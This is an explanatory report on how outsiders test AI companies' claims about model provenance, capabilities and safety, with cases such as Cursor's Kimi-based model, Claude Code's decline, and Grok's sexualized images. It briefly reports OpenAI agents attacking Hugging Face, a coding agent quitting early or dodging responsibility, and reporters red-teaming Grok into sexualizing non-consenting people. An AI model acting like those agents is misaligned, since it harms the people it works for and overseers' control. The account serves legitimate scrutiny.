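# Independent Scrutiny of AI Product Claims: How Outsiders Test Them and What the Law Allows

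## Who checks AI companies' claims from outside, and what can they see?

Independent scrutiny of AI products is the testing or investigation of companies' public claims by people whom the product's maker does not pay, invite or supervise. It ranges from an evening's experiment with a chatbot to months of newspaper reporting. In March 2026, a developer who goes by Fynn on X inspected the network traffic of Cursor, a popular coding tool, and found the name of Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's announcement of its new model had not mentioned Kimi. Cursor confirmed the connection within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn needed only the product and a program that displays its network traffic.

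### Three kinds of claim

Fynn was checking a provenance claim, which is a company's statement or silence about which model a product runs on and who made that model. Silence counts because buyers draw conclusions from it. If a writing app advertises "our AI" but forwards every request to another firm's model, most customers will wrongly believe the company made the model, even though the advertisement doesn't explicitly say so.

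A capability claim is a company's statement about what its product can do or how well it scores, such as "Books your restaurant table for you" or "90% on a standard coding test". A safety claim is a statement that a product refuses, blocks, protects or secures something, such as that a homework chatbot will not discuss drugs with a child or that a voice recorder keeps its recordings private.

The evidence an outsider needs depends on the type of claim. The right single observation can come close to settling a provenance claim. One observation rarely refutes a capability claim, because a model can answer the same question differently on different tries, and one failure proves little against a product advertised with a 90% success rate. For safety claims, the evidence needed depends on the wording. One counterexample refutes a claim that a product "never" does something, but careful companies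 avoid that word, and a filter that stops 99 in 100 harmful requests is working even though it lets some through.

### The people who do the checking

The people who check AI companies' claims from outside include engineers who test tools in their own time, academics with no contract with the company, and journalists. In October 2026 Google opened a website where anyone can upload a picture and check whether it was made with AI tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia or Kakao. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) describes a test with an image of Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and Grimace, a McDonald's mascot, on a golf course. Google's Gemini tools had generated the whole scene, but Gemini wrongly identified it as a real photograph of the two men with Grimace added. This simple capability check shows that the detection can fail, but not how often it does.

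Hobbyists tend to gather in forums, and the best-studied is r/LocalLLaMA, a section of the website Reddit for people who run language models on their own computers. It opened in March 2023, and *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models* (2024), which searched its threads for discussion of testing, put it among the top five percent of Reddit's forums by size. Its users also discuss models from OpenAI and Anthropic that nobody can run at home. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) used a statistical model to sort the forum's posts by theme. By far the largest group, with 23,123 posts, was labeled "language model comparison and development". This group may be a catch-all, because its index is -1, which topic-sorting software commonly gives to posts that fit nowhere else. A separate theme, with 104 posts, covers leaderboards of open models. Neither count separates careful tests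 from opinions.

### How invited evaluators differ

Companies also choose evaluators themselves, and inconsistent use of the term "third party" causes confusion. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "third party assessments" for a program that includes "inviting external experts" to test its models. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, reserve "third-party" for research without a contractual relationship with the provider. They call contracted research "second-party" and in-house testing "first-party", and allow for grey areas throughout.

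On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would become "embedded assessors". They can see material that other outsiders can't, including source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). But according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers consider this far short of the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff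 it has not pre-approved.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the terms of Apollo's access, which limit what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so. These terms seem reasonable for handling secrets, but they also give OpenAI some control over what evidence is published, which Cursor never had over Fynn's post.

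METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the group accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter a model's use. METR evaluates some models at the developer's invitation and others as an outsider, and it labels each report either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Of the 15 reports on its list, 12 were partnerships. The other three concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models for download.

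Personal ties can matter even when no money is involved. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics have singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, as too close to the companies they would police. METR had investigated an attack by OpenAI's autonomous agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small. Uninvited testers can also have interests of their own, since a hobbyist may work for a competitor or enjoy the attention that a damaging post brings.

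### What each kind of access reveals

A tester the company hasn't invited can examine only what it sells or gives away, which means a consumer app, a programming interface, a downloadable model, or a physical device.

The consumer app is the natural place to check an advertisement's promises because it is what customers use. However, the tester controls almost nothing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what can change while the underlying model stays the same: hidden instructions, filters, memory, connected tools, and the routing of requests among several models. Routing rules can even vary by user or time of day. Two honest testers can therefore try the same app on the same afternoon and reach different conclusions. The app also doesn't normally reveal which model answered, except where its network traffic includes the model's name, as with Cursor.

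An application programming interface, or API, lets the tester's own program send requests to the company's model and collect the replies. The tester can then automate and repeat tests, and often name the model version. Repetition matters because rare failures are easy to miss. If a product misbehaves on 2% of requests of some kind, a person who tries 20 of them by hand has about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98 to the power of 20 is 0.67). It takes roughly 150 tries to have a 95% chance of catching even one failure. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warned that rate limits, the caps on how many requests a customer may send, can keep testers of public products from reaching statistically significant results. They also pointed out that a product's guardrails can hide what the underlying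 model can do.

Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary API access as black-box access, meaning the tester sees what goes in and what comes out. Even a large number of requests covers a tiny part of what users might type, and the results depend on the tester's skill at drawing out the behavior in question. Some interfaces also return data such as log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each piece of text in its reply. Charnock and colleagues class this as grey-box access and note that researchers can use the extra data to work out details such as a model's size. The company sees that as a leak of trade secrets, but it could help someone check a provenance claim.

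Another problem with testing through the API is that it differs from the app. In its guidance on trustworthy third-party evaluations, OpenAI acknowledges that key aspects of performance can change with what it calls the "harness", the software around a model that manages its tools, tracks information and recovers from errors. A company may earn its advertised score with one harness while customers use another, and an outsider who tests with a third may get a lower score even if no one lied.

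Downloadable weights remove most of these obstacles. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model privately, as often as their hardware allows, on a copy that the company cannot change. Having the weights gives the tester white-box access, the deepest level in Charnock and colleagues' scheme. The tester can watch the model's internal activity, retrain it to reveal behavior that its safety training suppressed, or compare its weights with those of a suspected ancestor. But the weights do not come with the training data, and they do not show what filters or instructions the company adds when it hosts the same model for customers. Some models are also far too large for an ordinary home computer. Kimi K2.5, the model under Cursor's product, has a trillion parameters. Many of the best-known commercial models have no public weights.

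A physical device, such as a talking toy or a wearable assistant, can be the most revealing product to test, because the buyer owns it and can take it apart. The tester can identify the chips, look for the software stored on them and record which servers the device contacts. A claim that a gadget does its processing "on the device" is easy to test by switching off the internet connection and seeing whether the feature still works. But the tester usually can't see what happens to a recording after it reaches the maker's servers, and a software update can suddenly change how the device works.

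All four routes reach only products on sale, so they miss much of what a company does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in the argument, since it was seeking an embedded role at the time, but the point also holds for any uninvited tester. A subscriber can test whether a chatbot refuses what its maker says it refuses, but can't check a claim about how the company supervises its unreleased models.

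### The legal terms

The law enters at each of these points, and US law matters most here because so many of the companies are American.

Anyone who signs up for an AI product agrees to a contract, its terms of service. Longpre and Appel note that a broad reading of common terms, such as bans on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", can deter people from looking for flaws. Some contracts also contain an anti-benchmarking clause, which forbids testing the product for comparison or publishing the results. A company can sue a customer who breaks the contract or close their account.

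Unauthorized access is a more serious accusation because it can be a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, punishes access to a computer "without authorization", and companies can also sue under it. Liability under the act therefore depends largely on whether breaking a website's rules or scraping (collecting data from web pages or apps by automated means) counts as unauthorized access.

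Copyright law affects testers through Section 1201, which forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so a device owner who gets past the encryption to read the code may violate this law even without selling or sharing a copy.

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, and both people and companies can sue over it. A tester whose findings are accurate should win, but defending the suit can still cost more than the tester has. Some plaintiffs count on this and file a SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation) to silence a critic through legal costs rather than to win in court.

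A safe harbor is a promise or a law that protects people from legal action or account bans if they meet stated conditions. For testers, the main condition is usually good faith, meaning that they set out to find and report a fault and took care to avoid harm.

### Why outsiders are needed, and what they lack

In 2024, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that openness by developers is not enough, because developers do not fully understand the risks of their own technology. They also argued that outside evaluators have strengths that in-house teams and contractors cannot match. Thousands of outsiders are willing to take part, and they notice different faults because they come from more places, disciplines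 and walks of life than the developers' staff. They also have no commercial or contractual ties to the company.

Independence seems the strongest of these arguments, because companies cannot gain it by hiring more people. Scale and diversity depend on who volunteers, and volunteers test what interests them. A forum of people who run models at home, for example, will probably test coding models more closely than a benefits office's chatbot.

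Outside evaluators also have few resources. METR gets free tokens from some companies, while a hobbyist generally pays for each request beyond a free allowance. The cost is trivial for 150 short questions but much higher for a thousand long software tasks. Inside data is even scarcer. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators get only the same access as ordinary users. Public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a company's own tests or reveal whether it softened or withheld bad results. When an outsider's score is lower than the advertised one, the outsider often cannot tell whether the company exaggerated or the test settings differed.

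Outside testers also had little legal protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of major model developers and found that none protected testers comprehensively and that the policies often discouraged their work. The California group described terms of service that in effect threaten safety researchers with bans or lawsuits. According to Longpre and Appel, many researchers respond by not reporting flaws they find, and others tell only one developer, even when the same flaw affects other companies' products.

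## How do outsiders catch false claims about what a model is or can do?

With only a paying customer's access, outsiders can check claims about a model's capabilities and origins in several ways. They can rerun the test behind a published score, read the labels an app sends over the network, count events in the logs of their own work, or write a new test of the claim. Some of these checks may breach the product's terms of service.

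### Rerunning a published score

Companies usually support a capability claim with benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. If the questions are public, an outsider can give them to the same model, mark the answers by the same rule and compare the totals. The comparison is fair only if the outsider uses the same model version, instructions and harness (the software that runs the model on the test).

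On September 6, 2024, Matt Shumer, chief executive of the New York startup HyperWrite AI, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". He said HyperWrite had made it by further training Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta publishes for download. A day later, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that its own results were significantly lower than Shumer's, according to Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI* (2024).

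Shumer blamed an upload error, saying the weights on Hugging Face differed from the model HyperWrite was running behind its private API. If so, outsiders had tested a damaged copy. Users on Reddit and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, then examined the public model and concluded that it performed more like Llama 3 than the newer Llama 3.1.

Anyone who has the weights can also check directly whether a model was built from another one. Further training usually changes each weight only a little, so the tester subtracts the suspected parent's weights from the model's, position by position. Small differences throughout suggest that the model was built from the suspected parent, while large ones suggest a different starting point. The method works only when both models have the same layout, and outsiders can't use it on a model that stays on a company's servers.

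This gap mattered for Reflection because some critics alleged that it was a "wrapper" around Anthropic's Claude 3, meaning software that passes the user's question to someone else's model. Downloaded weights can't be a wrapper, so the allegation made sense only for the private API, where outsiders had nothing to compare. On September 8, an X user called Shin Megami Boson publicly accused Shumer of fraud. Critics also found that Shumer had an undisclosed interest in Glaive, the company whose platform he said had generated the training data.

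Shumer apologized on September 10 for getting ahead of himself and promised a transparent account. Sahil Chaudhary, Glaive's founder, admitted that he was unsure what the model could do and that the advertised scores had not been reproducible. Neither had yet explained the discrepancy. The rerun showed that the published model didn't earn the published scores, but it didn't show fraud, since a mistake in marking the original answers could have produced the same gap.

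Even a careful rerun of a company's benchmark can reproduce an inflated score if the model saw the solutions in training. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) points out that benchmark makers often take public coding tests from old open-source projects, and that the same code ends up in models' training data. It notes that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on one popular test, SWE-bench Verified, after finding evidence that leading models could produce the reference solutions from memory.

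Cursor's remedy was a private benchmark, CursorBench, built from its own engineers' coding sessions. The tasks are larger than those in public tests, with a median solution that changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. The instructions are shorter and vaguer, as real requests tend to be. Keeping the tasks private prevents models from memorizing them, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test, so customers have to trust Cursor's score.

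Independent results on other tests give some indication of whether that trust is reasonable. Artificial Analysis tested Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026, on its own coding index. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63, behind GPT-5.5 at 65 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 67, with both rivals at high reasoning settings in their makers' own coding tools. The three models finished in the same order on CursorBench, with 63.2%, 64.3% and 64.8%. But Composer beat both rivals when Artificial Analysis ran them inside Cursor's tool, so changing the tool alone changed the winner.

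### Reading a product's network traffic

Reflection's critics had no way to see which model was behind the private API, but testers can sometimes find this out from the product itself. An AI app on a laptop usually sends requests to a server rather than running a large model itself, and the request often includes a label for the model that should answer. A tester can route the app's traffic through a proxy, a program that passes messages along and keeps a copy, and read the label.

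Fynn used this method on Cursor, which launched Composer 2 on March 19, 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) called the model "frontier-level at coding" and reported a score of 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, up from 47.9 for Composer 1.5. The company credited the gains to its "first continued pretraining run", which gave it a stronger base for the next stage of training. Specialists could infer from that phrase that Cursor had started from an existing model, but Cursor did not name it.

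According to VentureBeat, Fynn had set up a proxy within hours and found a model label containing "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The first part matches Kimi K2.5. The letters "rl" presumably stand for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and "0317" looks like a date two days before the launch. Fynn wrote that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" and advised Cursor to "at least rename the model ID". The post drew 2.6 million views.

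As Fynn's joke about renaming suggests, the method's main weakness is that a company's engineers choose the label and can call the model anything. Companies can also block this kind of interception, as Cursor had done for Composer 1.5. Fynn thought its failure to do so for Composer 2 was "probably an oversight", and Cursor soon closed the gap. Network labels can therefore catch only companies that are careless about hiding a model's origin, and the absence of a rival's name doesn't prove that a company built its own model.

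In this case the company settled the matter by confirming the connection. Co-founder Aman Sanger said leaving Kimi out of the launch post was "a miss," according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), which took the remark from TechCrunch's reporting.

But Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, disputed the word "just", saying that about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. The technical report supports the general point. It describes further training on a large collection of text, mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. Outsiders can't check the one-quarter figure, and it measures computing power rather than ability, so the Kimi base might still have supplied most of what the model knows. Fynn was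 right about where the model came from but too dismissive of what Cursor had added.

Moonshot AI posted that it was proud to see Kimi provide the foundation and said that Cursor had used the model under an authorized commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. VentureBeat still questioned whether Cursor had at first met the attribution requirements in Kimi's license. Either way, Fynn exposed an omission in Cursor's marketing, not theft.

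Cursor was more open afterwards. In a later post on the company's site, *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush named "an open base model, Kimi K2.5" in the first paragraph. The technical report explained that Cursor had chosen Kimi after comparing models on coding knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code. The original launch post still omitted the name on April 6. When Composer 2.5 came out, Chowdhry (2026) wrote in *Cursor* that it was built on the same open checkpoint as Kimi K2.5. By then Cursor had also begun to train new models from scratch.

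### Counting events in one's own logs

A company can change a product after customers have bought it, and a score from launch day will not show the change. Heavy users of coding agents have better evidence, because the software records each session on their own machines. They choose something countable that should track quality, count it for each day, and look for a date when it shifts.

On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo filed a public report (a GitHub "issue") about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". Laurenzo directed the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, which used Claude Code for difficult work, and had previously led a software project at Google. The report drew more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026).

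Her data covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls, which are the individual actions an agent takes, such as opening a file or running a command. Claw Times, drawing on The Register, reported that the average number of pieces of code Claude read before each edit fell from 6.6 to 2, and that Claude began to rewrite whole files instead of making small, targeted changes. The number of reads is a sensible measure because an agent that hasn't read the surrounding code is more likely to break it. But fewer reads could also mean that the agent was working more efficiently, so other measures are needed to support it.

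Another measure came from a script that ran whenever Claude tried to stop working and flagged stops in which it avoided responsibility for a problem, quit early or asked for permission it didn't need. The script flagged none before March 8 and about ten a day from then through the end of the month. The zero is informative only if the script was already running before March 8. Laurenzo also examined 17,871 "thinking blocks", the passages of reasoning that the model writes before it acts. *Why Claude Code Is Failing Complex Engineering Tasks*, by Java Tech Enthusiast, put the reported fall in thinking depth at 67%.

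A passage quoted in the Hacker News thread *Issue* shows that Claude Opus 4.6, the model under criticism, wrote the report from its own session logs. One commenter found it ironic that the report relied on a tool that supposedly could no longer think. The report's counts are more trustworthy than its explanations, because a short script can recount tool calls. But only Laurenzo's side held the logs, so other people could repeat the method on their own sessions but could not check her numbers.

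The head of Claude Code at Anthropic replied, and the issue was soon marked closed. Many users were not satisfied, and Fortune (2026) reported that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response. On April 23, Anthropic published a detailed account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three separate changes.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Long thinking had sometimes made the program appear frozen, and in the company's own tests, medium effort had been only slightly less capable. It reversed the change on April 7.

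On March 26 Anthropic changed its software to delete old reasoning from any session left idle for more than an hour. The software should have done this once, when the user came back, but a bug made it repeat the deletion on every later turn. As a result, Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

The last change, on April 16, was an instruction to Claude to keep its messages short. In later, broader tests, the instruction lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

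Anthropic's account confirmed Laurenzo's central complaint. Claude Code had become worse, and both March changes had reduced the reasoning available to the model. The changes also fit her measurements. Her script began to flag bad stops four days after Anthropic lowered the effort setting, and Anthropic linked the deletion bug to "forgetfulness, repetition, and odd tool choices".

Other parts of her report remain unsupported. She blamed updates in February, but the earliest change Anthropic identified dates from March 4, and in February the company had set the default effort for Opus 4.6 to high. Anthropic published no measure of thinking depth that could confirm or refute the 67% figure. It did mention that during this period it had changed how Claude Code displays thinking, and a user who counts visible reasoning could mistake that for a change in the model.

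InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concluded that the symptoms Laurenzo reported "align closely" with the three causes Anthropic identified, while noting that Anthropic had not verified every claim. That is slightly too generous, because the deletion bug had been live for only a week when she filed, and Anthropic made the April 16 change two weeks later. Most of the decline she measured in March must therefore have come from the effort setting, her own changing work, or something Anthropic did not identify. Comparing one team's sessions before and after a date can't separate these causes, although Laurenzo described her work environment as very consistent.

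Even so, the other methods would probably have missed the problem. The faults were in Claude Code's harness, and Anthropic found that its API was unaffected, so anyone who reran a benchmark through the API would have seen normal scores. Anthropic's internal tests didn't initially reproduce the faults either. Many of its staff used a different build from the public one, and two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug. The developer Simon Willison counted 11 idle sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, 2026). A user who finished every task in one sitting might never have encountered the bug, which may be why customers disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

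Anthropic thanked the people who had used its feedback command or "posted specific, reproducible examples online" for enabling it to find and fix the problems. Users kept checking after the fix. InfoQ reported that a Reddit user had found the instructions to be brief still in Claude Code's system prompt, the hidden text that steers the model, after Anthropic had announced their removal. Other Reddit users noticed that Claude Code was handing parts of tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. They could see this only after turning on detailed logging.

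### Building a new test

Sometimes a company makes a claim without publishing a score that outsiders could try to reproduce. On September 4, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a video of the model designing a printed circuit board, the flat board that holds and connects a device's electronic parts. Engineers first draw a schematic, a diagram of which part connects to which, and then do the layout, placing the parts and drawing the copper paths between them. Astra did the layout in KiCad, a design program.

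OpenAI called a printed circuit board designed by its model a "manufacturable PCB", according to Quilter's *Can LLMs Design PCBs?* (2026). The clip of the design run condenses almost three minutes into 15 seconds. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI presents electrical engineering as one example of the model's skill at using a computer and notes in a footnote that the clips are edited excerpts. The post includes dozens of benchmark scores, but none for circuit boards.

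To test a claim like this, an outsider must turn it into tasks and decide what counts as success. EEBench, a benchmark for electrical engineering, has 13 tasks in analog and digital circuit design and checks the answers by simulating the circuits. One task asks for a circuit that keeps a processor running for 20 milliseconds after the power fails, so that it can save a reading. The obvious solution is to use a capacitor, which stores charge, but some capacitors store much less than their advertised amount when voltage is applied, so a design based on that amount can fail. Simulation catches this kind of mistake without relying on an engineer's subjective judgment.

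Astra scored 69.3%, plus or minus 10 points. Posch (2026), in *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?*, an article for the electronics site Hackaday, described Astra as roughly level with Claude Opus 5, but cheaper and faster. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 39% on the same benchmark, so the improvement was large even allowing for the margin of error.

A score of 69.3% doesn't mean that 69 circuits in 100 worked, though, because technical performance makes up only 65% of the score. The other 35% rewards designs whose parts are cheap compared with a reference list. If EEBench simply adds the two, a total of 69.3% could come from perfect circuits with expensive parts, or from a technical score of only about 53% with the cheapest parts possible.

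A more serious problem is that EEBench doesn't test layout. Posch presented it as a test of OpenAI's claims. But the model in the video started from a finished schematic, while EEBench measures the design work that comes before layout. EEBench's makers acknowledge that their test can't yet show whether a model could take a product through layout, manufacture and first power-up. The result supports a broad claim that Astra is useful for electronics, but it provides almost no evidence about the specific claim in the video.

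The video is fair evidence that Astra can operate KiCad, place parts and connect them. It is less clear whether the boards work. Quilter explains that a board can have every connection and pass the software's automatic design checks yet still fail, for example because signals in neighboring copper paths interfere. It quotes a KiCad forum user who considered language models "moderately good at PCB design but still very bad with high frequency signals". Another engineer reported that three modest boards designed with AI had worked the first time. The claim seems to hold for simple boards, but OpenAI has offered little evidence for demanding ones.

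Both the testers and their critic have commercial interests, which complicates this case. Atopile, which built and funds EEBench, makes a tool for designing boards in code, intended for AI agents. It concluded from its benchmark that models know more about electronics than they can show through ordinary design programs, a finding that favors its own product. Quilter sells AI layout software that does not use a language model, and it argues that language models are poorly suited to layout. Both companies are open about their products, and Quilter says readers should treat its own published results with the same caution. Atopile's interest probably influenced which skills the benchmark covers, though it doesn't make the 69.3% wrong.

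*EDA Bench* is a closer test of OpenAI's claim. It has AI agents reconstruct 35 boards from public open-hardware projects in KiCad and checks whether each result behaves electrically as the design requires. Its makers built it because an agent can produce a board file that looks convincing but doesn't do its job, a fault that no viewer could spot in a 15-second video.

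## How do outsiders catch false claims about safety and security?

An outsider usually checks a safety claim by trying to make the product do what its maker says it won't. A failed attempt proves little, because the tester may not have tried the right thing.

Many failures also happen where outsiders can't see them. A teenager's conversation with a chatbot is private, and a police camera's video normally goes only to the police. Other failures would do harm if a tester caused them. Creating sexual images of children is a crime, so a tester can't safely check an image generator's filter by asking for one. Outsiders therefore count what a product has already published, test it on photographs of themselves, search the internet for equipment that a company has left open, or pretend to be the people a safeguard should protect.

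### Counting Grok's images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which also owns the social network X. Users could ask Grok's X account to alter a photo, and it would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photos, and requests surged after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on December 31. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards" that "we" were urgently fixing. The chatbot writes that account's posts, so the post is weak evidence of what xAI's engineers were doing.

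Grok posted its images publicly, so researchers could collect them without requesting any themselves. One early count, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), appeared on January 5 and covered more than 20,000 images. It found people in minimal attire in 53% of them, and 81% of those people presented as women. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of all the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, though not necessarily in a sexual way.

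On January 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and confirm within five days what it was doing about them. His office's press release, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), supported the demand partly with an unnamed analysis that resembles AI Forensics' count. It referred to "the 20,000 images generated by xAI" between Christmas and New Year, as if these were all the images xAI had generated in that period.

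*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found a far larger number. Its total came from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts from X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31 and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. The reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find those containing women and the other to judge whether they were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or about 1.8 million, contained sexualized imagery of women.

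The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period beginning on December 29. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the center's table, which classes 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualized. To estimate a total, the center took the share of the sample that was sexualized and multiplied it by the number of images Grok had made altogether:

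12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 0.64975

0.64975 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

The center reported a total of 3,002,712, which implies that it started from about 4,621,000 images, so each image in the sample stood for about 231 on X. The sample also included 101 sexualized images of likely children, which scales up to 23,338 across the site.

Chance has little effect on the main figure because the sample contains 20,000 images. The 95% margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children, 23,338, rests on only 101 images, so its range is proportionally much wider, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

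Labeling mistakes can distort an estimate more than sampling error. If the software had wrongly labeled one in ten harmless images as sexualized and made no other errors, the true total would be about 2.8 million, and the error would be six times the sampling margin. Rare categories are especially vulnerable. If the software mistook just one image in 200 for a sexualized child, it would produce about 100 false cases in a sample of 20,000, nearly as many as the center counted. To guard against this, the center's researchers also reviewed images by hand to confirm the cases that appeared to show minors, according to Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images*.

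The two totals also measure different things. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women, while the center included men and children. The center's definition covered sexual positions, sexual-looking fluids and revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, so Musk's own bikini picture would fit it. It applied whether or not the person shown had agreed, so the center's total of three million is not the number of victims. But even the lower estimate, 1.8 million images in nine days, leaves little doubt that Grok's safeguards had failed.

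### Checking X's fix

X limited image creation by Grok's account to some paying users on January 8. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X announced further restrictions on January 14 to stop Grok undressing real people. X said that Grok's public account would refuse all requests to show real people in bikinis or similarly revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

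Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a more systematic test. Nine reporters gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions. They told Grok that the subjects had not consented, though they were all colleagues taking part in the test. The reporters did not ask for nudity or explicit sex acts, so they avoided requesting images that US law may forbid.

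The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes two rounds of tests by reporters. In the first, from January 14 to 16, Grok produced sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the images would be used to degrade the person. In the second, on January 27 and 28, Grok produced such images in 29 of 43 attempts.

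The reporters also gave identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, none of which produced an image. This comparison strengthens the result because it shows that other companies had managed to block such requests. xAI did not address Reuters' detailed questions and repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

X's promise was about Grok's public account, and Reuters found that the account was no longer producing images in such large numbers. Reuters' test therefore doesn't quite contradict the promise, but it shows that anyone who took the announcement to mean X had fixed Grok as a whole was mistaken.

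*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, provides evidence against the narrower promise. The researchers used ten accounts to record Grok's public replies at random times between February 19 and March 27. They collected about two million conversations and analyzed 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 as cases where a user had explicitly requested a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had supplied one. One of the researchers reviewed every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analyzed. The share is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture. In about 5% of the confirmed cases, the user had asked Grok to replace someone's clothes with swimwear, which X had said in January it would no longer allow.

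The true rate may be somewhat higher. The researchers also checked 100 conversations that the AI model had not flagged, and their reported error rates imply that it missed about one real case among them. If it missed 1% of all 47,398 unflagged conversations, there would be about 470 more cases and the rate would be about 4%. That estimate is based on only about one missed case, so the correction could be much smaller or larger. The researchers also couldn't retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, possibly because X's moderators had removed some of them.

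Studies like this depend on access that X can cut off. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh complained that X had blocked AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, from researching AI-generated sexual images on the site.

### Finding Flock's open cameras

Outsiders could see Grok's failures because Grok published them, but most security failures stay hidden until someone looks for them. Flock Safety, a US company, leases cameras that photograph passing vehicles and use AI to record their license plates, makes and colors, which police can search. Flock told Axios that it has over 120,000 cameras nationwide.

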